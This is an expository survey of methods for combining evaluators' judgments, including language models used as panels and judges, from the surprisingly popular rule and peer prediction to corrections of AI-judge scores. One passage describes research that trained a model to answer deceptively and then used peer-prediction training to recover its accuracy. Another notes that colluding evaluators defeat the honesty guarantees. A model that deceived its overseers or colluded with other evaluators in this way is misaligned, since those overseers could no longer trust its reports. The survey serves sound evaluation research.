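Asking people how sure they are does not solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues proved that even unlimited data on votes and confidence can fit any answer being correct. They illustrate this with simplified models of two questions, Philadelphia and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is):

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
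| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "yes" voters | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" votes predicted by "no" voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no rule based on them could get both questions right. The predictions differ because people expect many mistaken "yes" votes about Philadelphia and few about Columbia.

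### What the theorem assumes

For yes-or-no questions, Prelec and colleagues proved that the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted, under these assumptions:

- The panel is infinitely large, and not everyone votes for the correct answer.
- Each person has private evidence, which is independent of other people's evidence given the truth.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about the question and knows how common each kind of evidence would be if either answer were true.
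- Everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly, votes by the same standard and reports honestly.

The proof has two steps. First, people vote for an answer when their evidence favours it, so an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false. In the opening example, "no" gets 40% of the votes when it is true and would get 7% if it were false. Second, people who aren't certain which answer is true predict a share between those two figures, so the average prediction for "no" is below 40%.

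Nobody has to be certain of the truth, but some people need evidence for it and must realise that others lack that evidence. If the "no" voters in the example expected most people to agree with them and predicted fewer than 30% "yes" votes, the average prediction would drop below 60% and the rule would side with the majority. If nobody had any relevant evidence, "yes" would get the same share of votes whether or not it was true. Well-informed predictions would then match the votes, so neither answer would get more votes than predicted and the rule could not choose between them.

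The rule can correct a shared bias only if the evaluators know about it. Suppose that evaluators expect 70% of their colleagues to pass a good answer and 30% to pass a bad one, but don't realise that they all favour long answers. A long, bad answer gets 70% "acceptable" votes. The evaluators' predictions of that share lie between 30% and 70%, so "acceptable" is surprisingly popular and the rule wrongly selects it.

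Some departures from the assumptions do little harm. If people make their predictions by assuming their own answer is true, the opening example still gives "no", because the average prediction rises to about 80%. But people who find the prediction too hard may say 50%, which pulls the result back towards the majority's answer.

With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues use a score instead:

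score of answer k = share voting for k × sum over all answers i of (share that k's voters predict for i / share that i's voters predict for k)

In the opening example, "no" scores 0.4 × (1 + 0.65/0.20) = 1.70 and "yes" scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.20/0.65) = 0.78. The guarantee now also requires that the people who vote for an answer consider it more probable than everyone else does.

### Experiments with people

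Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items in seven groups of participants.

| Participants | Question | Items per group |
|---|---|---|
| 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people from MIT | Is this city the state capital? | 50 |
| 39 online workers | Is this general-knowledge statement true? | 80 |
| 25 dermatologists | Is this skin lesion malignant? | 80 |
| 20 MIT students, 20 art professionals | Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 90 |

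Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which participants also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. Compared with a majority vote, it reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split.

The choice of questions probably increased the method's advantage over majority vote. Every capital question named the state's most populous city, which people often assume is the capital. Prelec and colleagues also chose the general-knowledge statements so that the majority in a pilot test was wrong on about half of them. Majority vote leaves much less room for improvement on questions that most people get right.

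The art results show how the rule can correct for a guessing habit that is sensible for individuals but makes a majority vote less accurate. Most artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognise a piece tend to guess that it is cheap. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The participants' predictions reflected this tendency, and the rule lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

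The evidence on forecasts is weaker. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), students predicted the results of 216 American football games. The rule was right on 51.4% of them and a majority vote on 53.9%. Among the students who scored highest on a football quiz, the rule was right on 60.2% and a majority vote on 59.0%, a difference of two and a half games (a tie counted as half). For 110 election races, the rule got 80.0% right and a majority vote 79.1%. Nobody knows the result of a game in advance, so even in theory the rule can only find the answer that the available evidence best supports.

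The rule is more promising for rankings. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked 720 online workers to rank sets of four places, films or artworks, and applied the rule to each pair of items within a set. It beat conventional voting rules even where the votes alone and the predictions alone were no better than random guesses. Rough predictions, such as which item most people would put first, were enough.

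### Language models as the panel

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether the rule works for AI models. They used five open-weight models from 2025: Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. When prompted separately, it also gave its confidence and predicted what percentage of language models would answer "yes".

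The questions came from four benchmarks: 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), and 100 each from BoolQ (reading comprehension), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training). The table gives the average accuracy across models at the higher randomness setting, with each model's answers combined separately.

| Method | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future |
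|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20% | 72% | 64% | 51% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| Most confident answer | 16% | 72% | 48% | 52% |
| Weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 46% | 51% |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 19% | 72% | 44% | 49% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

No rule beat a single answer by more than about two points on any benchmark. An appendix says that the surprisingly popular rule brought large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but the results don't show any.

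A problem in processing the answers may explain part of the sharp drop on Com2Sense. For a majority vote to do so much worse than a single answer, a model's answers would have to be fairly evenly split on many questions. The most common answer would then often change between the two randomness settings, but on this benchmark it changed in only 1.5% of cases.

On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reversing the rule by choosing the answer that was *less* popular than predicted gave an accuracy of 80%. Reversing the models' single answers would have worked just as well, so this result doesn't show that their predictions contained hidden knowledge. The exam includes only questions that leading models had failed, and a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of the right one. On BoolQ, the reversed rule would have been right only about 26% of the time. The exam results for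 individual models are also very imprecise because they are based on just 35 questions. For example, the surprisingly popular rule's 25% accuracy for the largest Qwen3 model has a 95% interval from 11% to 40%.

The theorem's assumptions help explain why the rule failed. Twenty-five answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge, so they don't include a group that knows more than the rest. The models were also good at predicting how popular an answer would be, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Accurate predictions can make the rule useless. If a model knows that 60% will say "yes" to this question, it will predict 60% whether or not "yes" is true, and any difference between the actual and predicted shares is prediction error.

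Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave the models strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Over 10,000 prompts, some pairs of models made choices with correlations of up to 0.35. The prompts had no correct answers, so shared habits must have caused the agreement. Such habits could also lower a panel's effective number of votes on real questions, though a shared preference for a letter differs from a shared false belief.

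Newer models would get more of the benchmark questions right, but the rule would still work only if some models had evidence that others lacked. The version of the study at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, retitled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, reaches the same main conclusion. It suggests treating agreement between models as a possible sign that a question needs checking, rather than as proof of an answer.

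### Predictions calculated from past answers

An aggregator can also calculate these predictions instead of asking evaluators for them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this by counting how often models give the same answers across a dataset. But these predictions are averages over many questions, so they can't show that a particular question is misleading.

If there are two answers in random order and the models ignore the order, the surprisingly popular rule becomes a weighted vote. Each model's weight is one minus its average agreement score with the others (the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements). When errors are independent, the most accurate models have the highest agreement scores, so they get the least weight. In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess. A majority vote with random tie-breaking is right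 87.5% of the time, while the surprisingly popular rule is right 75% of the time.

Experiments tested the rule with 16 combinations of four models on each of three datasets. It beat a majority vote in 15 combinations on UltraFeedback, where models choose the better of two responses, in four on a dataset about whether mothers in India would listen to health messages, and in none on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

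Ai and colleagues' own method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, adds the agreement score to each weight in the two-answer case. This gives more weight to models that agree with others, so the method has the same weakness as other methods that infer reliability from agreement. Despite its name, it does not choose the less surprisingly popular answer. It beat a majority vote in about 96% of combinations.

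Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, 2026) tried a looser variant of the original rule with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments. Each model gave a probability for every possible mark, and the variant chose the mark with the highest average probability. It doesn't compare actual with predicted popularity, so it doesn't test the original rule. Neither this variant nor the averages and medians reliably improved accuracy, because all three models overrated the weakest work and underrated the strongest.

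### Paying for honest answers

Someone who wants "no" to win can manipulate the surprisingly popular rule by predicting too few "no" votes. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that Prelec introduced in 2004. It pays people for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

The truth serum is a form of peer prediction, which pays evaluators according to how their reports relate to other people's reports, without checking either against the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted another form to language models. A separate "expert" model estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant earns

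log(probability after seeing the answer) − log(probability before)

In the opening example, the expert initially puts the probability that another person will say "yes" at 76%. This rises to 80% after a "yes" and falls to 65% after a "no". Someone who believes "no" can expect to earn about 0.03 by saying so and to lose about 0.03 by saying "yes". The gain from honesty is small because the answers are only weakly related.

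These figures assume that the others answer honestly. Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that if everyone has the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium (nobody gains by being the only one to lie), and no other equilibrium pays more. They also prove an approximate version for differing beliefs, which requires the pools of participants and experts to be large and to come from the same population. Neither theorem covers collusion. If everyone reversed their answers and the experts knew it, the answers would predict one another just as well, so the payments would be the same.

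Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on an 8-billion-parameter model that they had first trained to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge. However, only one of the four participants that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if most participants gave the same false answers.

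An honest answer in these theorems is one the evaluator believes, whether or not it is true. If all evaluators mistake confident prose for good reasoning, their honest answers will predict one another well, and the payments will reward them for their shared bias.

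## Trusted answers when most evaluators are biased

A panel can lead to the truth even when most of its members are biased, if someone supplies a few answers known to be correct. These trusted answers may be unnecessary when only a small minority is biased. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, consider yes-or-no reports from equally accurate experts, up to k of whom may lie arbitrarily. If k is a small enough share of the panel, the rule with the best worst case under absolute loss drops the k lowest and k highest reports and averages the rest. If half of the panel may lie, this rule leaves no reports to average.

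### A short list that contains the truth

Suppose that at least 30% of a large panel is truthful, and that 30% of evaluators score an answer at about 4, another 30% at about 6 and the remaining 40% at about 9. Each group is big enough to be the truthful one. The scores don't show which group that is, but they rule out a true value of 2. At most three groups can be this big, because four separate groups of 30% would make up 120% of the panel.

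In list-decodable learning, the aggregator returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that this is possible under very weak assumptions about the biased evaluators, who may collude and may even know what the truthful ones reported. If α is the truthful share, the list has on the order of 1/α entries. Biased reports close to the truthful ones can't shift the result much, and biased reports far from them form a cluster of their own.

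The theorem covers evaluators who each score many items. Truthful evaluators' reports must be independent, with the true values as their mean and a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. Some entry on the list is then within σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the truth, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the distance is 2.5σ for α = 0.3 and 5.5σ for α = 0.1. It combines the errors on all items, so the error per item is small if there are many items. Adding evaluators doesn't improve this guarantee, because biased evaluators can give scores close enough to the truthful ones to distort their cluster.

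The aggregator also cannot choose from the list using the reports alone, because a biased half of the panel could imitate the truthful half but shift every score by the same amount.

### Choosing from the list

Charikar and colleagues propose a semi-verified model, in which the aggregator gets many untrusted reports and a few trusted ones. The aggregator needs on the order of log m trusted reports to choose among m candidates.

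Suppose two camps of AI judges disagree about which answers are acceptable, and one camp is right on 90% of the disputed items. Someone gets trusted answers for three disputed items, picked at random, and sides with the camp that got more of them right. This selects the worse camp only if the better camp is wrong on at least two of the three items, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

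| Trusted answers | Chance of picking the wrong camp (better camp right on 90%) | Chance of picking the wrong camp (better camp right on 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 29% |

These probabilities don't depend on the number of items or the size of the camps, so the better camp could be a tenth of the panel. More trusted answers are needed when the camps are closer in accuracy. If the better camp is right on only 60% of disputed items, it takes about 85 trusted answers to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong camp to 3%, although a wrong choice also causes fewer errors.

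Trusted answers help choose between the camps only on items where the camps disagree. If they disagree on one item in ten, checking items at random takes ten times as many checks as checking only disputed items. Choosing the right camp does not correct that camp's errors, including any that both camps share.

A single trusted answer can resolve the mirror-image problem of the Dawid–Skene model. When evaluators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 all agree, they are right 99% of the time, so one trusted answer on such an item identifies the correct explanation with 99% probability.

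Camps among human raters are harder to find, because each rater usually scores only a few items and two raters may have none in common. The method in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) fills in the missing ratings, which is possible because reliable raters rank items in roughly the same way. A manager then rates a few random items and selects the raters whose filled-in rankings fit those ratings best. Reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, and the manager's ratings may be noisy as long as they are right on average.

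If the numbers of raters and items grow together, the manager's workload and each rater's don't grow with the size of the dataset, but they can still be large. Suppose that 30% of raters are reliable and the manager wants the best 30% of items, with an average quality within 0.1 of the ideal selection's on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's bounds are about 330 ratings for the manager and 1.2 million for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' figure is probably higher than necessary, but that the manager's is close to the minimum.

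### A fixed number of trusted answers for any number of items

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, proved that a fixed number of trusted answers can be enough even if truthful evaluators are a tiny minority. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each of the n items has a yes-or-no true value.
- Each evaluator reviews r items, picked uniformly at random.
- A share α of evaluators is good, meaning that each of their reviews is wrong with probability at most p, independently of the others. The rest may report anything.
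- α is greater than 1/(2 − 2p)^r.
- The number of evaluators is on the order of n^r.
- The trusted answers are correct and cover a random sample of items.

The aggregator can then infer all but a small share ε of the true values, with a probability of failure as low as desired. The number of trusted answers it needs depends on ε, r and the permitted probability of failure, but not on n.

| Items per evaluator | Good share needed, p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | n^r for 100 items |
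|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 19% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% | 10²⁰ |

The more striking rows are purely theoretical because they require too many evaluators, as the last column shows. The method needs so many because it compares people who reviewed exactly the same set of r items, and every possible set must have enough reviewers.

The case of two items per evaluator shows where the threshold comes from. A pair of items has four possible combinations of answers. If 30% of evaluators are good and never err, the true combination gets at least 30% of the reports on that pair. The four shares average 25%, so some other combination must fall below 25%, and the aggregator can rule it out. If only 25% were good, the other evaluators could split their reports evenly among the three false combinations. Each of the four would then get 25%,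 and the reports would give no information about which one is true.

Suppose that the aggregator has ruled out "yes" for item 1 together with "no" for item 2. If item 1 is a "yes", item 2 must then be a "yes" too. Every other item is linked to item 1 in a similar way, through either a "yes" or a "no" on item 1. One of these two values must therefore determine at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call it the optimistic value, and the opposite one pessimistic. The aggregator proceeds as follows:

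1. Guess that every item has its pessimistic value.
2. Compare the guesses with a few trusted answers.
3. If they all match, keep the guesses, since few of them are likely to be wrong.
4. If one doesn't match, that item has its optimistic value, which determines at least half of the remaining items. Fill these in and repeat with the rest.

Each round either ends the search or at least halves the number of open items, so the number of rounds needed to reduce the open items to a given share of the total is the same for a thousand items as for a million.

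Some errors are unavoidable. If the reports establish only that no two items are both "no", at most one item can be a "no", but finding it might require checking nearly all of them.

### Truthful evaluators who make mistakes

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) needs far fewer reports, but it assumes that the true labels follow a rule that software could learn from correctly labelled examples. Its method looks for majorities too large to be wrong. Suppose that 30% of workers are truthful and have an error rate of 1%. Even if everyone else colludes, a wrong label gets at most 70.3% of the votes on average, so a clearly larger majority must be right. When the majority is too small to trust, the method obtains a trusted answer and removes every worker who got that item wrong. Colluders can therefore avoid removal only by answering such items correctly, which does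 no harm.

This procedure also removes truthful workers who make a mistake. It works only if it removes biased workers at a higher rate than truthful ones, so the proof requires truthful workers' error rate to be below α/16 on every item. With 30% truthful workers, that is 1.9%, which few human raters could achieve on a difficult task. Methods that lower a worker's weight gradually penalize a single mistake less. When truthful workers rarely err, the number of trusted answers needed is on the order of 1/α, regardless of the number of items.

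For numerical scores, the obstacle is that even the best entry on a short list is only roughly right. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in semi-verified results typically depends on α and doesn't shrink as trusted reports are added. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a longer list can solve this if truthful reports have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. To get within a distance ε of the truth, the list needs a length of about

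exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

apart from a constant factor in the exponent, and no method can do better. With α = 0.25 and that factor set to 1, the list has about 2,200 entries for ε = 0.5 and 10⁸³ for ε = 0.1.

Choosing from such a list takes far fewer trusted reports than the list has entries, because the number of reports depends on the logarithm of the list's length. For ε = 0.1, it takes about 19,000 trusted reports, ignoring constants, each a full set of scores from an evaluator known to be truthful. Averaging trusted reports alone would take about 100 reports for each item scored, so using the untrusted reports reduces the number of trusted reports needed only above roughly 190 items. Finding the list may also take an impractical amount of computing.

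### Correcting a judge's average

Trusted answers can also correct the average score that an AI judge gives a system, without identifying any truthful evaluators. Comparing systems can require this correction. Suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks two models by comparing their answers with its own. Both models are right wherever the judge is. Model A also gets 5 of the other 20 questions right, and model B gets 15 right. On those 20 questions, the judge marks the models' right answers wrong and their wrong answers right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. Their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that on yes-or-no questions a judge always reverses the ranking of models that are right wherever it is right and also on some questions it gets wrong.

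The simplest correction is to measure the judge's average error on n trusted items and apply it to the judge's average on N other items:

corrected average = judge's average on the N items + average of (trusted answer − judge's answer) on the n items

If both sets of items are random samples from the same source, the judge's expected score is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves the expected trusted answer. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the method is unbiased for any sample sizes and doesn't require estimating the judge's error rates separately.

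The invented judge from earlier passes 90% of acceptable answers and 30% of unacceptable ones. If half of all answers are acceptable, it passes 60%. Among 200 trusted items, on average it would fail 10 acceptable answers and pass 30 unacceptable ones. The correction to the pass rate is therefore (10 − 30)/200 = −0.10, which lowers it to the correct 50%. The correction doesn't change the judge's verdict on any single answer, so the judge still passes the same unacceptable answers.

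The variance of the corrected average is

variance of judge's answers / N + variance of (trusted − judge's answers) / n

The first term vanishes if the judge scores enough items. The second depends only on the number of trusted items, so adding trusted answers makes the error converge to zero, but adding only AI scores does not. For the invented judge, the variance in the second term is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the trusted answers alone. With unlimited AI scores, 100 trusted answers therefore give about the same accuracy as 132 without AI scores.

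With a judge that is barely related to the truth, the simple correction can be noisier than using the trusted answers alone. A better version adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = trusted average + w × (judge's average on the N items − judge's average on the n items)

Setting w to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best w for the invented judge is 0.625, which makes 100 trusted answers as good as 160. If ρ is the correlation between a judge's answers and the true ones, using the judge can multiply the effective number of trusted answers by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). Here ρ² is 0.375, so that factor is 1.6.

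*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan studies. If a study would need 200 human ratings without AI and ρ² is 0.7, it needs 65 when an AI judge rates 2,000 items. However many more items the judge rates, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, checked the gains in simulations with up to 1,000 items. The effective number of trusted labels was about 1.6 times the actual number at ρ² = 0.4 and 2.3 times at 0.6, but the benefit was small at 0.2 or below.

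Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction because a judge agrees well with people. In one synthetic example, a developer tells a system to write more plainly, which improves its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but makes it shorter. The judge tends to give longer feedback higher scores, and it scores the new version 0.08 points lower. Yet its agreement with the developer was 0.83, where 1 is perfect, on a sample they both graded. As in Kishore's simulation, high agreement concealed a bias towards length. Such a bias can be small compared with the differences in quality between answers and still hide the difference between two versions of a system.

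### Why a weaker judge saves at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method that uses only the scores, and not the content of the items, can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than that of the model it evaluates, so in that case such a method can at most halve the number of labels.

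For example, suppose that a model is right on 90% of items and a judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. The judge could achieve this by passing every answer, which would be useless. At best, it catches all of the model's failures and its own errors are all false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, half of them wrongly. This gives ρ² = 0.44 and a gain of 1.8. Better models fail less often, and a judge that errs as often as the model fails can't locate those failures precisely.

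The limit matters most for new models that outperform every available judge. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2024 and earlier, the greatest possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts was below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the gains on MMLU, but they stayed below two when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

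There are several ways around the limit:

- **A better judge.** Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the upper limit rises from two to four.
- **Choosing which items to label.** The theorem assumes uniform random sampling. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a smaller model to choose items and needed 144 labels instead of 200 on one benchmark. Kim calculates smaller savings from labelling more of the items on which the judge is unreliable: at most 12.9% in the cases considered, and barely 2% when the judge's reliability varied only moderately.
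- **Accepting some bias.** *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds assumed bounds on the judge's error rates into the estimate. The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't apply, but the result then depends on those bounds being right.

The same limit applies to human raters. If crowdworkers' majority verdicts are right less often than the evaluated model is, even unlimited crowdworker labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels.

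### Which answers can be trusted

Trusted answers must come from items that resemble the rest, whether they are used to choose between camps or to correct an average. If a judge overrates only long answers and all the trusted items are short, the measured error is zero and the correction does nothing. A biased camp may also look better than the truthful one on items that its bias doesn't affect. Choosing the trusted items at random avoids both problems. Arawjo adds that developers must not use the same items to tune the judge, because its error on them would then be smaller than its error elsewhere.

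The trusted answers must also be correct, although choosing between camps tolerates random errors better than correcting an average does. Suppose the person who supplies the answers gets 10% of yes-or-no items wrong at random. In the two-camp example, the chance of picking the wrong camp with three answers rises from 2.8% to 8.6%, but more answers still reduce it towards zero. More answers don't remove the error in the corrected average, because random mistakes on yes-or-no items pull it towards 50% and so act as a bias. If a model is right on 90% of items, these trusted answers will put its accuracy at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

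A systematic bias in the trusted answers is worse, because it determines which evaluators count as truthful. Meister and Valiant see this as useful. A company with a large, anonymous survey could ask a few students about some random products and use their replies to extract the opinions of all the students in the survey. But if the trusted answers come from experts who are swayed by confident prose, the same method will find the evaluators who share that weakness and return their verdicts as the truth.

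## Weighting evaluators by measured loss

Instead of removing evaluators who get a trusted answer wrong, an aggregator can lower their influence a little at a time. This is the idea behind a method called multiplicative weights. All evaluators start with equal weights, and after each check the aggregator multiplies each weight by

exp(−rate × loss)

The loss is the penalty for that evaluator's report, such as its absolute or squared distance from the right answer. The rate sets how much a single check counts. The aggregate is the weighted average of the reports, with the weights rescaled to add up to one.

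An evaluator's weight is proportional to exp(−rate × total loss), so the order of good and bad reports doesn't affect it. At a rate of 0.5, an evaluator who loses one point more per check than a colleague has 61% of the colleague's weight after one check, 8% after five and 0.7% after ten.

*The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) reports that researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory have discovered the idea repeatedly, and that a similar method dates from the early 1950s. Freund and Schapire's version, which uses exponential factors, is called Hedge.

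### The classical guarantee

Arora and colleagues give the example of an investor who asks a group of experts each morning whether a share price will rise, and who loses a dollar for each wrong prediction. Following the majority does not protect the investor, because the majority may be wrong every day. The experts may copy one another, and the price may move in whatever way hurts the investor most. Multiplicative weights can still keep the investor's losses in proportion to those of the best expert, although nobody knows until the end who that is.

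The result is simplest for numerical scores. Suppose that N evaluators face T checks, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the loss is convex, which means that an average report never has a larger loss than the reports have on average. (Absolute and squared distance are both convex.) Then

aggregate's total loss ≤ best evaluator's total loss + ln(N) / rate + rate × T / 8

A short proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), which yields a somewhat larger last term, compares the sum of all the weights with the best evaluator's own weight:

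1. Without rescaling, each weight starts at 1, so the sum starts at N.
2. Each check multiplies the sum by roughly exp(−rate × average loss), where the average uses the current weights. The sum therefore falls quickly if much of the weight is on evaluators who do badly.
3. The sum can't fall below the best evaluator's weight, which is exp(−rate × best evaluator's total loss).
4. Taking logarithms, the average losses can't add up to more than the best evaluator's total loss plus ln(N)/rate, apart from a correction for the "roughly" in step 2. By convexity, the aggregate's own loss is no larger.

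A high rate shrinks the second term of the bound and inflates the third. At the rate that balances them, the aggregate's excess loss per check is at most √(ln N / 2T):

| Checks | 10 evaluators | 1,000 evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | 0.186 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.019 |

A hundred times as many evaluators raise the bound by only 73%, so it costs little to include evaluators of unknown quality.

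Yes-or-no verdicts are harder to combine because the aggregator can't answer "70% yes". Suppose one evaluator always says "yes", another always says "no", and the truth is always the opposite of the aggregator's verdict. The aggregator is wrong every time, but one of the evaluators is wrong at most half the time. No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee fewer than twice the best evaluator's mistakes. Picking an evaluator at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, removes the factor of two from the expected number of mistakes.

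The guarantee holds under almost no assumptions because it only compares the aggregate with the best evaluator, on whatever loss the aggregator measured. If all evaluators overrate an answer by two points, the aggregate does too, and the guarantee still holds.

### Forecasts checked against a thermometer

Weather forecasts can be checked against measurements every day. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2025) combined eleven temperature forecasts for each of 33 French weather stations and scored them against the measured temperatures, using data from March 2020 to September 2023. The table gives root mean squared errors. "In hindsight" means that the researchers picked the best option for each station and forecast period after seeing all the results.

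| Method | Error (°C) |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.41 |
| Best single forecast in hindsight | 1.37 |
| Multiplicative weights | 1.27 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 |

Multiplicative weights did better than the best single forecast, although its guarantee doesn't ensure this. A mixture can do this because the forecasts' errors partly cancel. Of the three more elaborate methods, whose guarantees adapt better to easy data, only one beat multiplicative weights, by 0.01 degrees. Pfitzner and colleagues conclude that a forecaster can't choose a method from the bounds alone.

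A weighted average also can't fall outside the range of the reports. During ten days in one December, almost every forecast for Chamonix was too warm. Only two stayed close to the measurements, and both came from the cold end of a set of simulations, which is too cold on average. The researchers kept such forecasts in the panel so that the true temperature would nearly always fall within its range. So a biased evaluator can be valuable if everyone else errs in the other direction.

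### Distance from the other evaluators

No instrument measures the quality of an AI system's answer. Many "truth discovery" methods in crowdsourcing instead measure how far each evaluator is from the rest of the panel, or from the panel's average, so the result depends on the panel being mostly right.

Suppose the true score is 0, eight biased evaluators report 10, and two truthful ones report 0. Each biased evaluator differs by 10 from two of the other nine, so its average squared distance from them is 200/9, or about 22. Each truthful evaluator differs by 10 from eight, so its average is 800/9, or about 89. Any rule that penalises distance will take weight away from the truthful pair. One version of Meir and colleagues' method, which makes weights inversely proportional to an error estimated from these distances, gives each biased evaluator 16 times the weight of a truthful one. This moves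 the aggregate from 8, the plain average, to 9.8. Meir and colleagues proved that, for numerical scores in general, measuring distance from the plain average produces the same weights.

Meir and colleagues also derived a formula for what distance from the others measures. For one item and a large panel, it is

expected squared distance = own squared error + panel's average squared error − 2 × own bias × panel's average bias

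Squared errors here are expected values, so they include both bias and noise. The first term is what the aggregator wants, and the second is the same for everyone. The last term rewards evaluators for sharing the panel's bias. In the example, a biased evaluator's expected distance is 100 + 80 − 160 = 20 and a truthful one's is 0 + 80 − 0 = 80. (The exact figures of 22 and 89 are higher because they leave out each evaluator's zero distance from themselves.)

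The method can still tell good evaluators from bad ones if the bad ones are few enough. When the good evaluators are unbiased and the bad ones all share a bias, this is certain to work on average if

share of bad evaluators < (bad evaluators' squared error − good evaluators' squared error) / (2 × squared bias)

If both groups are equally noisy, the limit is one half. It can be much lower if the biased evaluators are very consistent. Suppose that people are unbiased with a noise variance of 4, and that AI judges overrate an item by 2 points with a noise variance of 1. The AI judges have an expected squared error of 5 and the people 4, so the limit is (5 − 4)/(2 × 2²), or 12.5%. Once AI judges make up more than 12.5% of the panel, they look more reliable than the people, even though they are less accurate.

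A better formula for comparing reports wouldn't solve the problem. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study a system that learns which actions to take from evaluators' scores when, in some situations, fewer than half of them are honest. They conclude that without outside checks, any method can lose a fixed amount per step on average, however long it runs.

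Their conclusion is right, but the proof contains an error. It compares two possible worlds that are supposed to produce identical reports. But they define the worlds so that all evaluators agree in one and a minority dissents in the other, so the reports distinguish the two.

The example with ten evaluators suggests a fix. If 20% of the evaluators are truthful, as before, the same reports could also come from a true score of 10. In that case, two of the eight evaluators who reported 10 would be truthful, and the other six would be biased but happen to be right about this item.

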